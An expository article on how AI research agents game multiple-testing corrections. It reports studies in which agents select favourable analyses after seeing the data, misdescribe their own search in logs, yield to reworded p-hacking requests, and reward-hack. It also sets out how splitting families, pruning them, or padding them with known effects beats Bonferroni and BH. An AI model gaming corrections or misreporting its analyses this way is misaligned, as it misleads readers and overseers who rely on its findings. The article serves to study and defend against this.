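# How research agents can game multiple-testing corrections, and which corrections resist

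## Multiplicity corrections and the inputs an agent controls

A multiplicity correction raises the standard of evidence for each test when an analyst runs several. Analysts need one because anyone who tests enough hypotheses will eventually get an impressive result by luck. Scientists have used these corrections for decades, mostly on studies in which people chose a modest number of hypotheses and ran the tests themselves.

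A research agent, meaning an AI system that plans an analysis, writes and runs the code, and reports the findings, can try many analyses quickly and inexpensively. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had each agent fit 100 candidate statistical models. A run took roughly 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. A multiple-testing correction can adjust for all 100 models, but if the agent also supplies the correction's inputs, it can often reach a favourable answer without making an arithmetic error.

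### Why many tests produce false discoveries

A test starts from a null hypothesis, the claim that there is no effect, for example that a drug does not change blood pressure. If that claim is correct, it is called a true null. The test yields a p-value, which *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) informally explains as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a data summary at least as extreme as the observed one. The statement expressly rules out reading the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true, so a p-value of 0.03 does not mean there is a 3% chance that the drug has no effect.

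Corrections rely on p-values being valid. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, calls a p-value valid if, when the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the p-value is at or below c is at most c, for any c between 0 and 1. An analyst rejects a null hypothesis by deciding that it is false, and so announces a discovery. If the analyst does this whenever p ≤ 0.05, a true null is rejected at most one time in 20. Rejecting a true null is a false discovery.

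The discussion so far concerns a single test, and the chance of a false discovery grows with more tests. If an agent runs 20 independent tests of true null hypotheses, each with an exact 5% chance of a p-value at or below 0.05, the chance of no false discoveries is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance of at least one is therefore about 64%. With ten tests it is about 40%. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for companies that run trials, gives the same calculation for errors in the drug's favour only, with a 2.5% chance of error per test. The chance of at least one such error is about 5% for two independent endpoints, 7% for three and 22% for ten. Correlation between the endpoints may reduce this inflation but does not remove it.

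### Two error rates

Someone has to choose which kind of error to limit before applying a correction. A family is the set of tests that an analyst corrects together, and two error rates for a family are the most widely used.

The familywise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false discovery in the family. If V is the number of false discoveries, then FWER = P(V ≥ 1).

*Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) introduced the false discovery rate (FDR). Let V be the number of false discoveries and R the number of all discoveries, true and false. The FDR is the expected value of V/R, with V/R set to zero when there are no discoveries. Counting those cases as zero makes the FDR possible to control. If every null in the family is true, every discovery is false, so V/R equals 1 whenever a procedure rejects anything. Averaging only over the cases with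 rejections would then give 1 for any procedure that ever rejects.

When all the nulls are true, the FDR equals the FWER. Otherwise the FDR is less than or equal to the FWER, and the gap can be large. An analyst who makes 20 discoveries in every study, exactly one of them false, has an FDR of 5% and an FWER of 100%. Whether this is acceptable depends on the use. Benjamini and Hochberg give the example of screening chemicals for potential drugs, where a few false leads waste some laboratory time later. They accept the stricter FWER when one wrong rejection is likely to spoil the overall conclusion, such as when picking a single treatment from those that beat the standard one.

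Both rates are long-run figures, so an FDR of 5% does not mean that at most 5% of the discoveries in a particular paper are false, and it does not indicate which ones are.

### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

Write m for the number of tests in the family and α for the error level, usually 0.05.

The Bonferroni correction rejects every null hypothesis whose p-value is at most α/m. Each true null has at most an α/m chance of rejection, and there are at most m true nulls. The probability that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities, so the FWER is at most α regardless of how the tests depend on one another.

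Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, noticed that this wastes some of the error budget. Holm's method runs as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m. If it is larger than that, stop and reject nothing.
3. Otherwise reject that null hypothesis and compare the next p-value with α/(m − 1), the one after with α/(m − 2), and so on.
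4. Stop at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. That null hypothesis and all those with larger p-values survive.

To see why the loosening is safe, suppose that N of the m nulls are true. By the Bonferroni argument, all N of their p-values exceed α/N with probability at least 1 − α. When they do, the procedure has rejected only false nulls by the time it reaches the first true one. There are at most m − N of those, so the current threshold is at most α/N, the true null is not rejected, and the procedure stops. The argument again requires no assumption about dependence between tests.

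Holm's method rejects everything that Bonferroni rejects and sometimes more. In Holm's example of ten independent tests, four nulls are true, four are badly wrong and two are moderately wrong. Bonferroni rejects both moderately wrong nulls with probability 0.439, and Holm's method does so with probability 0.565.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) controls the FDR instead:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
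2. Give the i-th smallest the threshold iα/m.
3. Find the largest i whose p-value is at or below its threshold.
4. Reject that null hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values, including any that missed their own thresholds.

If an analyst rejects every hypothesis with a p-value up to some cutoff t, the expected number of false discoveries is at most mt. Dividing mt by the number of rejections gives a cautious estimate of the false share, and BH picks the largest cutoff that keeps this estimate within α. Each additional rejection under BH therefore makes the next one easier, which matters to anyone who might have to police an agent.

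Benjamini and Hochberg proved that BH keeps the FDR at or below α when the tests are independent. Hemerik explains that the result also holds under a certain kind of positive dependence, in which, roughly, p-values tend to rise and fall with those of the true nulls. A more conservative variant covers every kind of dependence.

Benjamini and Hochberg illustrated their procedure (BH) with a published trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients, which had been reported without any correction. They sorted its 40 hypotheses into four families, one of which held 15 cardiac and other events after treatment began. The four smallest p-values in that family were 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0019 and 0.0095, and the fourth was for the comparison of deaths. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.05/15 = 0.0033, so it rejects only the first three nulls. Holm's method also stops at three, since 0.0095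 exceeds 0.05/12 = 0.0042. BH rejects all four, since 0.0095 is below 4 × 0.05/15 = 0.013. Whether the trial showed a reduction in deaths therefore depended on the choice of correction. It also depended on the grouping, which was sensible but which Benjamini and Hochberg chose after the p-values had been published.

### A trial with ten outcomes

A smaller invented case is easier to follow through different kinds of gaming. A trial compares a treatment with a control on ten outcomes, and the ten tests give these p-values, already sorted:

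| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | BH threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.47 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
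| 9 | 0.76 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Three outcomes pass at 0.05 without a correction, but none passes under Bonferroni, Holm or BH. The smallest p-value, 0.008, exceeds Bonferroni's threshold of 0.005. Holm's method starts with the same comparison and stops there, so the rest of its column isn't used. To reject anything, BH requires a row in which the p-value is at or below the threshold in the last column, and no row meets that condition. The honest result of this trial, at a level of 0.05 and with all ten outcomes in one family, is that no outcome shows an effect.

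The first outcome is close to being a discovery, though. Its adjusted p-value, the smallest level at which a given procedure would reject its null hypothesis, is 0.08 under all three procedures. An agent that worked at a level of 0.10 would count it as a discovery.

The honest result also doesn't mean that the treatment does nothing. The claim that all ten nulls are true is called the global null, and Hemerik points out that a test can sometimes reject it even when no individual null can be rejected. Whether that happens here depends on the test. Fisher's combination test sums −2 ln p over the ten outcomes and gets 37.3, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.011 if the tests are independent. But outcomes measured on the same patients tend to be positively dependent, and this tends to make Fisher's test reject too often. If the trial's plan had named Fisher's test and independence were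 credible, the agent could fairly report evidence of an effect on at least one outcome, without saying which. It could not fairly report this if it had switched to Fisher's test because the other three found nothing.

### What the guarantees assume

The proofs above treat m, α and the list of hypotheses as constants. The original papers mention this only in passing. Benjamini and Hochberg write that the hypotheses are "assumed to be known in advance", and Holm calls the level "predetermined". Hemerik warns that choosing α after looking at the data or the adjusted p-values may invalidate the procedure. Under the FDA guidance, a company should specify its endpoints, analyses, correction method, any unequal weights and, for methods that test in sequence, the order of the tests before the trial's results exist. It should not change the plan after learning which patients received which treatment.

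In general, the family of tests, their order, the correction method and the level must not depend on the p-values. The order in which tests are run does not affect the results of Bonferroni, Holm or BH, but it matters a great deal for procedures that test hypotheses one at a time.

Suppose an agent looks at ten p-values from true nulls, keeps the smallest and applies Bonferroni to a family of one. With m = 1, the threshold is 0.05. Bonferroni's proof assumes that this p-value has at most a 5% chance of falling at or below 0.05. That is true for any outcome named beforehand, but if the tests are independent, the smallest of ten p-values has a 40% chance, the same as with no correction.

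Strictly, the condition is that a choice must not depend on the p-values, and a choice made after the trial can still meet it. Suppose an agent drops an outcome after the trial because a sensor failed in half the clinics. The guarantee still holds if the agent would have dropped the outcome whatever the p-values were, but nobody else can check what it would have done. Practical rules therefore restrict when choices can be made, because a log (the record of every test with its time, p-value and decision) can show when the agent made each one.

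### The four inputs

An agent that runs its own analysis may control several inputs to the correction. It may choose the family of tests, and a smaller family gives each test a looser threshold. It may choose the order of the tests, which under sequential rules determines how much of the error budget is left when it reaches a doubtful hypothesis. It may also choose the method and level, so it can try several corrections and keep the one that rejects the most hypotheses. Finally, it may choose how many redundant tests to run. Redundant tests, whose results are largely determined by other tests already in the log, distort any rule based on counting.

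Wasserstein and Lazar ask researchers to disclose the number of hypotheses they explored, all the analyses they conducted and all the p-values they computed. An agent can disclose all of this and still game the correction through how it arranges the tests. Hiding tests and inventing p-values are separate offences, and the defence against them is a harness, which is software outside the agent's control that runs the tests. The following discussion assumes that the agent's log is complete and its p-values are correct.

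### Two kinds of failure

Suppose the nulls for all ten outcomes are true and the tests are independent. Before any data arrive, an agent announces that each outcome is its own family, and it tests each at 0.05. Every family then has an FWER of 5%, as the agent states, but a reader who wants to know whether the treatment has any effect still faces a 40% chance of at least one false discovery.

A second agent waits for the p-values, picks the outcome with the smallest one and declares it the only member of the family. It also reports an FWER of 5%, but the true rate is 40%.

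Both agents leave the reader equally badly off, but only the second has said something false. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) write that a result supports a claim only when the claim, the way the study was run and analysed, and the method's guarantee are all compatible. The second agent's selection is incompatible with its stated guarantee, so the guarantee fails. The first agent's procedure satisfies its guarantee, but that guarantee no longer protects the claim the reader cares about.

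Requiring the agent to commit to a family before it sees any p-values stops the second agent but not the first, which did commit. In the first agent's case, somebody has to decide which claim the correction should cover, and statistics alone does not settle that. The FDR allows a less obvious version of the same failure. Because it averages over a whole family, controlling it gives a reader who cares about one discovery out of fifty no assurance about that one.

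An agent can fail in either way without intending to. It may divide ten outcomes into families by organ system because textbooks do, without considering thresholds. It can also break the guarantee merely by inspecting the data or revising an analysis after seeing its results. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) point out in *Inference After Coding Agents* that either step makes the chosen analysis depend on the same data as its p-value. When Miao and colleagues gave agents opposing beliefs, but no instruction to hunt for small p-values, the agents reached opposing conclusions from identical data. Some agents add a multiplicity correction unprompted, but Gunsilius and colleagues found that this did not repair the error rate, because the family the agents corrected for also depended on the data.

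## How AI agents correct their own tests

Many agents correct for multiple testing without being told to, but seldom in a way that protects the reader. The best evidence comes from a trial that Gunsilius and colleagues simulated. It had 2,000 participants at four sites, and half the people at each site were randomly assigned to an invented employment-support programme. The researchers then generated nine outcomes, including employment, earnings, debt and psychological distress, at 6 and 12 months after the programme. They designed the data so that the programme had no effect on any outcome.

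Each agent received the data and a codebook that fixed the basic method, a regression of an outcome on treatment with robust standard errors. The agent could choose the outcome, the follow-up date, the group of participants and the control variables. According to the prompt, the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study". The agent was free to explore, but had to explain its choice and discuss the alternatives. Nobody asked it for a small p-value or a correction.

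Four agents each analyzed 100 such datasets. The headline p-value was at or below 0.05 in 97 of GPT-6-Luna's 99 usable reports (98%), 88 of GPT-6.1-Sol's 100, 74 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 100 and 52 of Claude Opus 5.5's 97 (54%). An analysis named in advance would have produced a p-value that low about 5% of the time.

The errors came from choosing among analyses after seeing the data, not from the regressions themselves. In a companion version of the trial, Gunsilius and colleagues ran Luna's programs on new datasets with no effect, and the programs rejected the null hypothesis 4.1% to 5.9% of the time. The trial gave Luna many analyses to choose from, since nine outcomes at two dates make 18 tests before any subgroup analysis. The result also held when the data came from three published studies instead of being invented. The real treatment was replaced with a placebo, which was either a random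 reshuffling of the real one or made up, and Luna reported a significant effect in 97% of 102 datasets.

### How often the agents corrected

The agents' written reports look better than these rates suggest. Gunsilius and colleagues had a model read each report and record whether the agent had applied a correction to its lead finding, how many tests the correction covered, and what a reader would learn from the first 800 characters. The percentages below are shares of the reports whose lead finding had p ≤ 0.05. All of those findings were false.

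| Agent | Reports leading with p ≤ 0.05 | Applied a correction | Median number of tests counted | Corrected p-value in the opening | No concrete reason for doubt in the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 97 of 99 | 58% | 90 | 7% | 85% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88 of 100 | 100% | 312 | 25% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 of 100 | 100% | 342 | 7% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 of 97 | 96% | 378 | 10% | 35% |

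Three of the four agents corrected for multiple testing almost every time, and over a great many tests. With 312 tests, Bonferroni's threshold is 0.00016. But their reports usually opened with the uncorrected result and gave the correction further down. The count of corrections combines Bonferroni, Holm, permutation methods and any others, so it doesn't show which method each agent used most.

The agents never returned a corrected p-value as their headline number. However, the prompt also asked for a small program that would rerun only the chosen test, without repeating the search, and output its p-value. An agent that followed this instruction closely would return an uncorrected number.

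The opening of a report is a fairer guide than the headline p-value to what a hurried reader would believe. Sonnet led with a false finding in 74 datasets, but in 65% of those reports it also disclosed in the opening that the finding failed, for example because it did not survive a correction. About 23 of Sonnet's 100 reports opened with a false finding and gave no concrete reason there to doubt it. The same calculation gives about 18 of 97 for Opus, 62 of 100 for Sol and 82 of 99 for Luna. Sonnet is therefore much closer to Opus than to Sol on the openings, although it looks closer to Sol on the headline p-values.

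Correcting inconsistently also loses real discoveries. In a version of the trial with a moderate true effect on employment, Sol reported the same analysis on 49 datasets. It corrected for 18 tests in 40 runs and made no correction in the other nine. With these choices, 30 of the 49 true effects stayed significant. A correction calibrated on how Sol behaves when there is no effect would have kept 39. The nine extra effects had p-values between 0.003 and 0.02, too large for Holm's first threshold of 0.05/18 = 0.0028. Three other runs had p-values in the same range but kept their findings because Sol hadn't corrected them.

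### Why counting the tests that were run is not enough

An agent that counts only the tests it happened to run can exceed its target error rate, even if it always corrects, puts the corrected p-value first and never miscounts.

Take an agent with ten independent outcomes, all true nulls. It tests the first at 0.05. If it gets a discovery, it stops and truthfully reports a family of one. Otherwise it tests a second outcome, applies Bonferroni over two tests, and stops if the new p-value is at most 0.025. It carries on like this, using 0.05/3 for the third test and 0.05/10 for the tenth. Every report contains a correct count and a correct Bonferroni calculation. The chance of reaching the end without a discovery is

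(1 − 0.05/1) × (1 − 0.05/2) × … × (1 − 0.05/10) = 0.862,

so the agent makes a false discovery 13.8% of the time. With 100 outcomes the figure is 23%. The agent would have stayed within 5% if it had used the final number of outcomes from the start, but its count depended on when it got lucky.

An agent can run into the same problem with a single test. Gunsilius and colleagues give the example of a minimum-wage study in which the agent could look at either teenagers or adults. Suppose it plots both groups, sees a stronger response among teenagers, and tests only them. Its log contains one test, but both analyses belong in the family because the agent would have tested adults if they had shown the stronger response. If the groups are independent, there is no effect in either, and the agent always picks the group with the smaller p-value, it gets a false discovery 9.75% of the time.

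The family of tests therefore has to be fixed before the data arrive and contain every analysis that the agent would report on any possible dataset. Even a complete log can't supply this list, because it doesn't record what the agent would have done with different data.

Gunsilius and colleagues measured how incomplete the log is, using a well-known dataset on 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, collected around New Jersey's 1992 minimum-wage increase. They asked Sol for the most statistically compelling finding among the analyses it could justify. Sol ran 26 specifications (versions of the regression with different outcomes, samples or controls), chose one with a p-value of 0.027 and used Holm's method to adjust it to 0.70. When they reran Sol on random subsets of the restaurants, the number of tests it counted ranged from 6 to 194. On the full data with the state labels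 shuffled, the number ranged from 12 to 1,252, although half of the runs counted between 24 and 36. Between 25% and 36% of the reruns, depending on how the researchers made the comparison, ended with an analysis that wasn't among the original 26.

Extending the list of tests doesn't fix the method. Sol's reruns produced 129 distinct analyses, and a Bonferroni correction over just 38 tests raises a p-value of 0.027 to 1. Even correcting for the original list of 26, which was too short to guarantee control of false positives, left the finding non-significant.

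Selective reporting can still mislead readers when the family of tests is complete and fixed. Bonferroni limits the chance of a false discovery across all datasets, but a reader sees only the analysis that the agent chose to report. Suppose an agent rarely reports one small subgroup, and does so only when the subgroup's p-value falls below the corrected threshold. The family's error rate can stay at 5%, but in datasets with no effect, every report of that subgroup is a false discovery.

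### Telling the agent which error level to use

A natural response is to give the agent a standard of evidence. *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, 2026) tried this on simulated investment returns. Each agent received 700 months of returns and eight candidate predictors, and had to say whether its own forecasting model would beat the simplest benchmark, the average of past returns. Under the neutral instructions, the agent could decide how much evidence it needed before saying yes.

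In 110 samples with nothing to predict, Sol reported a winning model 16% of the time, Opus 34%, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B 35% and GPT-6.1 Terra 44%. For comparison, Liu ran a conventional test on the same samples, using one regression for each of the eight predictors and one for the average return over the preceding year, with Holm's correction over the nine p-values. It rejected the null hypothesis in 8% of the samples, above the nominal 5%, but with only 110 samples the difference could be chance.

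These agents had no rule to follow, and they did find real signals. When a true predictor explained 1% of the variation in returns, Terra reported a winning model in 84% of samples, while the conventional test found a predictor in 56%. Most of that advantage came from accepting weaker evidence. When Liu loosened the test to produce as many false positives as each agent, no commercial agent detected clearly more than the test did, and Qwen3-32B detected less.

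Liu then added one sentence to the instructions for the three commercial agents. It required them to report a winning model only if they would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level, "taking into account every specification you evaluated".

| Agent | False positives, no level named | False positives, 5% level named | Detections, no level named | Detections, 5% level named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
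| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

(Sol and Terra have slightly different baseline rates here because Liu reran them, in case their developer had changed the models in the meantime.)

The sentence nearly eliminated false positives, but it also made Sol and Terra almost useless for finding weak signals. Any stricter standard misses some real signals, but a conventional test with a 1% false-positive rate would still detect about 25% of these. Opus did better, detecting 45%, compared with about 39% for a conventional test with a false-positive rate similar to Opus's.

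I would not read the table as evidence that naming a level makes the agents achieve it. The agents still chose the test and decided how to account for their search, and the three agents interpreted the same sentence very differently. For Opus, the 95% interval for the false-positive rate extends to 8%. Verdicts varied between runs even without the added sentence. When each agent analysed 20 null samples three times, the commercial agents reached the same verdict all three times on only 70% to 85% of the samples.

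### Selection under pressure

An agent that counts 26 tests when it should have counted 129 has made a careless correction, because it tried to account for its search but got the family of tests wrong. Selection under pressure happens earlier, when somebody's wishes affect which result the agent carries forward. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) similarly distinguishes an analyst's intelligence, the ability to use suitable methods, from integrity, which suffers when the analyst p-hacks, or searches through analyses until one gives a significant result.

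Asher, Malzahn, Persano and colleagues tested this directly on two widely used coding agents in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (February 2026). Hall, a co-author, writes in *AI is already 10x-ing academic research. How do we get to 100x?* that the agents were "surprisingly responsible" and even scolded the researchers for trying to p-hack, but that the researchers could easily get around this. Persano, another co-author, writes in Free Systems' *Things Are Getting Stranger* that models refuse an explicit request to p-hack but comply immediately when the request takes another form. Neither summary gives a rate, so the results can't be compared with the percentages from the simulated trial.

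They do fit something Gunsilius and colleagues saw in Sonnet. In the minimum-wage study, where the prompt openly asked for the most statistically compelling finding, Sonnet declined to lead with it in 97% of reruns. In one run it explained that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". In the simulated trial, the milder request for a compelling and defensible finding produced a significant result 74% of the time. The two tasks differ in more than their wording. Sonnet named the famous study behind the restaurant data in 19% of its reruns, although disguising the data barely changed its behaviour. Sol never declined the open request, and Luna declined it three times in 3,000.

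In that study, Luna could measure employment in four main ways and could include or leave out controls for the restaurant chain. It chose each option at least twice as often when that option gave the most significant result as when it didn't, and one option 12.6 times as often. A stronger model reviewed the analyses one at a time, without seeing the p-values, and judged 98.5% of them methodologically sound, so a reviewer who sees only the finished analysis would usually find nothing to object to.

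The agent's own account may not help either. In a separate task on immigration and support for welfare, Luna ran the same regression on six survey questions and kept the one with "the clearest negative estimate". In its log, Luna described the extra regressions as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model". When Gunsilius and colleagues reran Luna on subsets of the countries, it picked that analysis 2.42 times as often as usual if the result looked at least as strong as the original.

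It is less clear which kinds of pressure work, and this seems to change between model generations. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the experiment in which Miao and colleagues gave agents opposing beliefs. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, they got similar results. Significant effects in the expected direction were reported by 13 of 18 agents with an anti-immigration persona and 9 of 19 with a pro-immigration one. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agents reported such effects. But Luna found something significant in 98% of the empty trials, so a model can resist an assigned ideology and still give in to a request for a good story.

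Other studies of biased prompts suggest modest effects. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), a biased prompt raised the number of runs hand-coded as supporting the hypothesis from 2 to 5 out of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 out of 20 for Codex, while both agents fitted fewer models on average. These counts are too small to be strong evidence. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports that pressure can raise accuracy. When its prompt told agents to try alternative approaches and keep the results closest to the original paper's, Codex's accuracy on individual tasks rose from 62.1% to 74.1%. But the task was to reproduce those results, so the agents were searching for the right answer, whereas the same kind of search in a trial with no effect would produce false discoveries.

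Pressure can also change an agent's verdict when the data stay the same. Liu gave the commercial agents identical samples, some with a true predictor and some without, and varied one sentence about earlier research. Opus reported a winning model in 32% of samples when the sentence described prediction as very unlikely to work, and in 61% when it described a genuine signal. The rate rose from 19% to 59% for Sol and from 34% to 87% for Terra.

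### Exploiting an enforced correction

In all of these experiments, the agent could skip the correction, apply it badly or leave it out of the opening paragraph. A harness that applies the correction itself removes those options. An agent under pressure to produce discoveries would then have to manipulate the inputs it still controls and arrange its tests according to how the rule penalizes them. This deliberate exploitation is different from the two behaviours above.

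None of the studies described here rewarded or trained an agent under an enforced correction. Liu's 5% instruction comes closest, but the agents applied it themselves, and did so conservatively. The expectation of deliberate gaming is inferred from the mathematics of the corrections and from how AI systems behave in other tasks.

In the earlier trial with ten outcomes, the smallest p-value was 0.008, which counts as a discovery under Bonferroni if its family has six or fewer members. If an agent's reward rises with the number of discoveries, a smaller family increases the reward, even when every p-value is correct and every test is logged. Training on such a reward would favour whatever habits produce small families, even if the agent had no concept of cheating.

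The behavioural part depends on reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, found that two open-source systems for automated research peeked at test data during training and chose easier benchmarks over representative ones. Something similar happened by accident in one of Liu's experiments. The simulated returns came from a limited pool of past values, so some sequences recurred, including in the later months that Liu had held back for evaluation. In 41 runs, Terra submitted a model that used these repeats to forecast the next return. Such a model can beat the benchmark without a real predictor, but a diligent search for patterns might also produce it, so submitting it doesn't establish intent.

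An agent's intent is hard to infer from its results alone. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a study of reward hacking under pressure, therefore assessed agents' code and reasoning separately. The code was used to determine whether an agent had cheated. Model judges then checked its reasoning for signs that it had recognised a conflict, called its own approach a hack, or considered whether an auditor would notice.

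For multiplicity corrections, a simpler comparison needs no access to the agent's reasoning. An evaluator runs the agent many times on the same data, half of the time with the rule enforced and half without it, and compares how the agent groups its tests. An agent that divides ten outcomes by organ system in both conditions is probably following a textbook. If it divides them only when the rule is enforced and one large family would yield fewer discoveries, it is responding to the rule.

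## Fixing which tests count as one family

Even when a harness applies the correction, the agent may decide which tests the correction covers. It can split a family of tests, drop some of its members, or add tests that it knows will pass. In the trial with ten outcomes, treating them as one family at a level of 0.05 gives no discoveries under Bonferroni, Holm or BH. Each of the agent's three moves produces discoveries from the same p-values.

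### Splitting and pruning

Bonferroni's threshold for ten outcomes is 0.005, so the outcome with the smallest p-value, 0.008, fails. If the agent divides the outcomes into two families of five, the threshold becomes 0.05/5 = 0.01 and that outcome passes. If the agent instead forms a family from only the three smallest p-values, Holm's method compares 0.008 with 0.0167, 0.021 with 0.025 and 0.034 with 0.05, and rejects all three null hypotheses.

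To see the cost, suppose that all ten nulls are true and the tests are independent.

| Arrangement | Threshold for the smallest p-value | Chance of at least one false discovery |
|---|---|---|
| One family of ten | 0.005 | 4.9% |
| Two families of five | 0.01 | 9.6% |
| Five families of two | 0.025 | 22% |
| Ten families of one | 0.05 | 40% |
| Only the three smallest p-values | 0.0167 | 15% |

Counting only the three smallest p-values as the family breaks the correction's guarantee, because the agent must see the results before choosing them. Yet this produces false discoveries less often than treating ten tests as ten separate families, which an agent could commit to in advance. Somebody therefore has to fix the families early and also either limit their number or make them share an error budget.

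Splitting causes a similar problem under BH. With ten true nulls, two families of five produce a pooled list with an FDR of 9.75%. *Adjusting for Selection Bias in Testing Multiple Families of Hypotheses* (Benjamini and Bogomolov, 2011) gives an example with some real effects, where 20 of 76 pooled discoveries are false. The example shows that limiting the average false share across selected families does not limit the false share of the pooled list.

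They also show that a pooled list can have an acceptable FDR while some of the families in it have a high one. An agent working under BH can exploit this by making its family larger.

### Padding with known effects

BH compares the i-th smallest of m p-values with iα/m, so a p-value faces a looser threshold when more of the others are smaller. An agent can exploit this by adding sure rejections, which are tests of effects already known to exist. In a medical trial, it might test whether taller patients weigh more or whether older patients take more medicines. These tests are real, their p-values are correct and practically zero, and the agent logs every one.

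If the agent adds k such tests, the trial's smallest p-value moves to rank k + 1 in a family of 10 + k. One added test raises that p-value's threshold from 0.005 to 2 × 0.05/11 = 0.0091, so 0.008 passes. With four added tests, 0.021 also passes, and with twelve, so does 0.034.

The last two columns of this table are calculated as if all ten null hypotheses were true and all the tests were independent, and do not use the trial's actual p-values.

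| Known effects added | Trial outcomes that pass | Chance of a false discovery among the ten | FDR of the whole family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 0.008 | 9% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 0.008, 0.021 | 24% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.008, 0.021, 0.034 | 30% | 1.7% |
| 90 | 0.008, 0.021, 0.034 | 37% | 0.5% |

Adding known effects to the family lowers its official error rate even as the results about the treatment get worse. For independent tests with exact p-values, the FDR of BH equals the level multiplied by the share of nulls that are true. When 90 of 100 tests are known effects, that share is 10%, so at a level of 0.05 the FDR is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5%. When BH does make a false discovery, it is usually one of about 91 discoveries and adds only about 1% to the share that are false.

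But readers care about the ten tests of the treatment, not about whether taller people weigh more. Any discoveries among those ten are false, and the FDR for them alone is 37%. BH controlled the FDR across all 100 tests, but that doesn't guarantee control within the ten.

Under BH, the threshold for any p-value is at most α, so padding the family with known effects cannot make the outcome with a p-value of 0.12 significant. In the extreme, padding lets the agent test each outcome at 0.05, as if there were no correction.

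It fails under the familywise methods. Ten added tests halve Bonferroni's threshold to 0.0025. Under Holm's method they change nothing, because by the time the method has rejected all ten known effects, ten tests remain and the next threshold is 0.05/10 = 0.005, as before. (An agent that wants to hide an effect can still add tests that it expects to fail, and some sequential rules reward sure rejections in a different way.)

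### Reporting only some of the discoveries

Padding works because the reader looks at only part of the list. The same problem arises when an analyst shortens an honest list, because the FDR guarantee covers only the set of rejections that the procedure returned. Goeman, de Heide and Solari (2025), in *The e-Partitioning Principle of False Discovery Rate Control*, trace this problem to Finner and Roters (2001), who showed how researchers can "cheat with FDR", knowingly or not, by cutting down the set afterwards.

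Biologists often make a volcano plot, which shows effect sizes against p-values, and keep only the significant results with large estimated effects. Goeman and colleagues write that discarding the other significant results destroys FDR control. Even keeping only the smallest p-values from a BH list is unsafe if the analyst decides how many to keep after seeing them.

*Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control* (Katsevich, Sabatti and Bogomolov, 2018) gives an example with hypotheses arranged in a tree, such as disease categories that divide into more specific diseases. A procedure makes six discoveries, one of them false. The analyst then drops every general category for which a more specific discovery exists, because the general category looks redundant. Three discoveries remain, including the false one, so the false share doubles from 1/6 to 1/3. The filter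 can raise the false share because it tends to keep specific hypotheses, which are more often true nulls.

*Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) is more permissive, arguing that an analyst can pick out the important discoveries and keep the FDR guarantee as long as the choice is independent of the p-values. The padded trial shows that this condition is too weak against an agent. Even if the agent chooses to highlight the ten treatment outcomes before it sees any p-value, their FDR is 37%, because they include every true null. The proof assumes that the true nulls are scattered at random among the discoveries. The choice must therefore also be unrelated to which nulls are true, and an agent that planted the known effects cannot claim that.

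Katsevich and colleagues offer a repair called Focused BH, for a filter that the analyst specifies in advance. To estimate the false share at a cutoff t, ordinary BH divides mt by the number of all rejections, whereas Focused BH divides it by the number that survive the filter. It then picks the largest cutoff at which this estimate stays within α. Suppose the agent adds ten known effects to the trial and the filter keeps only the treatment outcomes. The estimates at the three smallest p-values are then

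- 20 × 0.008/1 = 16%
- 20 × 0.021/2 = 21%
- 20 × 0.034/3 = 23%

All three estimates are above 5%, and so are those at the larger p-values, so nothing passes. The known effects still enlarge m but no longer count as discoveries, so padding now makes the agent's task harder.

The proofs require conditions on the filter and on how the p-values depend on one another, and they don't cover a filter that the agent invents after seeing the results. For such a filter, an analyst needs a method whose guarantee holds for many possible subsets at once. Familywise error rate (FWER) control holds under any filter, because if a list contains no false discovery, no part of it can contain one.

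### When the procedure estimates the share of true nulls

Unlike BH, some FDR methods estimate from the data how many null hypotheses are true. They find more real effects as a result, but they also lose BH's limit on padding.

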